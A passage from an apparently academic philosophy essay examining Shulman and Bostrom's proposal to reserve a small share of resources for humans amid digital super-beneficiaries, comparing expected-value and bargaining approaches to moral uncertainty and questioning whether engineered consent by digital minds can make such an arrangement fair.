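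With 10²⁰ lives at stake, even a tiny credence in the total view is enough for it to swamp the human-centred view. Suppose a flourishing humanity is worth 10 billion good lives on the human-centred view, and C achieves 90% of that. Choosing C over B then gains 9 billion lives on the human-centred view and loses 10¹⁶ on the total view, so we should choose B if our credence in the total view is above about one in a million.

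This calculation assumes that a unit of human welfare matters equally on both views. We could instead scale the views so that the gap between the best and worst policies is the same on each, as in the table of the three policies. C then has the highest expected value for any credence in totalism between about 9% and 99.98%. Greaves and Ord likewise find that scaling of this general kind leaves open whether the total view would prevail in realistic cases.

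Greaves and Ord also consider whether their results discredit the method of maximising expected value. In a case called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any reward you name. Refusing seems rational, although a large enough reward would make handing over the wallet worthwhile in expectation. Greaves and Ord think their realistic cases are more like insuring a house, partly because an honest enquirer should probably have a credence of at least 1% in the total view or a close relative of it, and partly because most people see settling other planets as neutral at worst. The second reason does not apply to policy B, which would horrify most people, so the objection to maximising expected value is stronger here. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that an uncertain person should set aside something for existing humans,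 even if she thinks this is probably not the best use of resources.

### Giving each view a share

Other methods treat moral views as parties that negotiate. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If 60 delegates represent totalism, 40 represent a human-centred view, and all vote for their favourite policies, B has a 60% chance of winning and A has a 40% chance. The totalist delegates then have an expected score of 60 and the others have 40, so both groups do far better by agreeing on C. Under majority rule, the totalist delegates could impose B without bargaining.

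*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses a formula from the mathematician John Nash instead of a vote. For each option, we work out how much better it is, on each moral view, than what would happen without an agreement. We then raise each gain to the power of our credence in that view, multiply the results, and choose the option with the highest product.

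Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine that a representative of each moral theory owns resources in proportion to our credence in that theory and can trade with the others. Suppose we have 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming children and 40% in one that favours soup kitchens. If there is nothing to trade, we split our donations 60 to 40. By contrast, if we maximised expected value and each theory rated its own charity five times as highly as the other's, we would give everything to deworming.

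On both bargaining methods, multiplying all of one theory's values by ten makes no difference. The huge number of lives at stake therefore gives totalism no extra bargaining power. To compare the methods, suppose the human-centred view gives a share s of all resources a value of s/(s + 1/90,000), which makes 0.01% worth 90% of the maximum. For Nash's formula, suppose also that each view gets nothing if there is no agreement. Humans then receive these shares:

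| Method | 1% credence in totalism | 50% credence | 99% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with human welfare equal on both views | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash's formula | 3.3% | 0.33% | 0.033% |
| Ownership in proportion to credence | 99% | 50% | 1% |

At 50% credence, Nash's formula achieves about 99.7% of the maximum on each view. Dividing ownership in proportion to credence leaves humans with far more than they need, because their representative has no reason to give the surplus away and the totalist has nothing to offer for it. Both bargaining methods give humans more than 0.01% even when we are 99% sure of totalism, so if either is right, policy C gives humans too little.

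Bargaining methods also have problems. Because the parties are imaginary, it is unclear what would happen if they failed to agree, and the answer can change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that when both views value resources in proportion to their amount, Nash's formula can be indifferent between splitting the resources and holding a lottery for all of them, though a lottery is surely not what most people mean by compromise. Between humans and super-beneficiaries, the split is much better than a lottery, because a small share already gives humans most of what they want. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one way of maximising expected value. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote a later version in which they find it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

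If we divide resources because we doubt totalism, we lose that reason when we stop doubting it. All these methods give humans nothing once our credence in totalism reaches 100%, so they would not protect humans from a fully convinced totalist who takes power.

### Institutions and limits on copying

Property law and courts could protect the human share, but only while the people or machines that enforce the law want to protect it. Shulman and Bostrom say the protection has to last indefinitely, even though highly capable machines will outnumber and outpace the humans and animals it is for. They suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that have very good lives, want to preserve the arrangement, and would build the same commitment into later generations.

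To last, the supermajority of loyal minds would need the limits on reproduction and on copied votes that Shulman and Bostrom propose for basic incomes and elections. If loyal minds outnumbered disloyal ones by a million to one and only the disloyal minds copied themselves, the disloyal minds would catch up after 20 doublings. The limits may be fair, but they would be hard to enforce, because they would have to apply to any hardware that could run a mind, including hardware on other planets.

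The commitment could also weaken over time. If each generation has a 99.9% chance of passing it on intact, the chance that a thousand generations all succeed is about 37%. If a new generation of digital minds appeared every three weeks, a thousand generations would take about 58 years. Exact copying would reduce the risk, but designers will presumably want to improve on each generation as well as copy it.

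### Whether designed consent counts

The supermajority would support humans because its designers had made it do so, which looks like manufacturing consent. To judge this, Shulman and Bostrom use two principles from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to these principles, beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they are made of different materials (substrate non-discrimination) or came into existence in different ways (ontogeny non-discrimination). Mathers objects that the first principle's name is misleading, because someone who thinks that only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have interests.

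The principles don't rule out policy C, since equal status need not mean equal shares. But they give us reason to ask whether we would accept the same treatment of human children. Parents routinely teach their children to respect their elders and existing institutions, but most people would be much more uneasy about engineering sperm and eggs to produce children with specific loyalties, so designed consent appears to fail this test. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such engineering may be wrong even if it is safe and available to everyone, because it gives parents detailed control over a child's inclinations and bypasses the child's own mind.

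They reply that digital minds differ from children because human reproduction has a natural default, whereas a programmer has to choose some preferences and may as well choose ones with good consequences. This is a reasonable defence of choosing preferences, but not of choosing whichever ones suit the designer. Parents have to send their daughter to some school, but it would still be wrong to pick one that trained her to give them her wages.

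The other difference is that an engineered loyalty might conflict with a human's deeper inclinations and leave her feeling guilty or thwarted. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers could make a digital mind more unified, or give it a respect for human interests that hardly affects the rest of its life. This would reduce the risk of suffering, but the objection to control would remain, since a mind with no inclination to complain is, if anything, easier to exploit.

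The consent of minds designed to accept an arrangement can't show that it is fair, because designers could create minds that agreed just as happily to unpaid labour or early deletion. Shulman and Bostrom treat the minds' endorsement as additional support for protecting humans. Endorsement would make the arrangement more stable and save the minds from frustration, but the argument for its fairness has to rest on other grounds, such as moral uncertainty or the need to avoid conflict.

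How much the digital minds would give up also matters. For someone with an income of $50,000, 0.01% is $5 a year. If we discovered that our makers had given us a mild wish to spend that much on protecting an older species, few of us would feel enslaved, and many would keep paying. We would probably mind much more if we were unable to reconsider. Designers could explain the reasons for the arrangement and leave the minds free to reject it, which would make their support more meaningful but less reliable.

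Making the commitment permanent could also preserve a moral mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that early lock-in could leave later decision-makers unable to bring about a very good future even if they tried. If totalism is true and digital minds can never give up the arrangement, the future loses 0.01% of its possible value. If totalism is false and digital minds abolish the human share, humanity may permanently lose everything. The second mistake is far worse when losses are measured as proportions, but the first is a loss of 10¹⁶ lives when they are measured in lives on a single scale. Someone who maximises expected value on that scale would rather risk the second.
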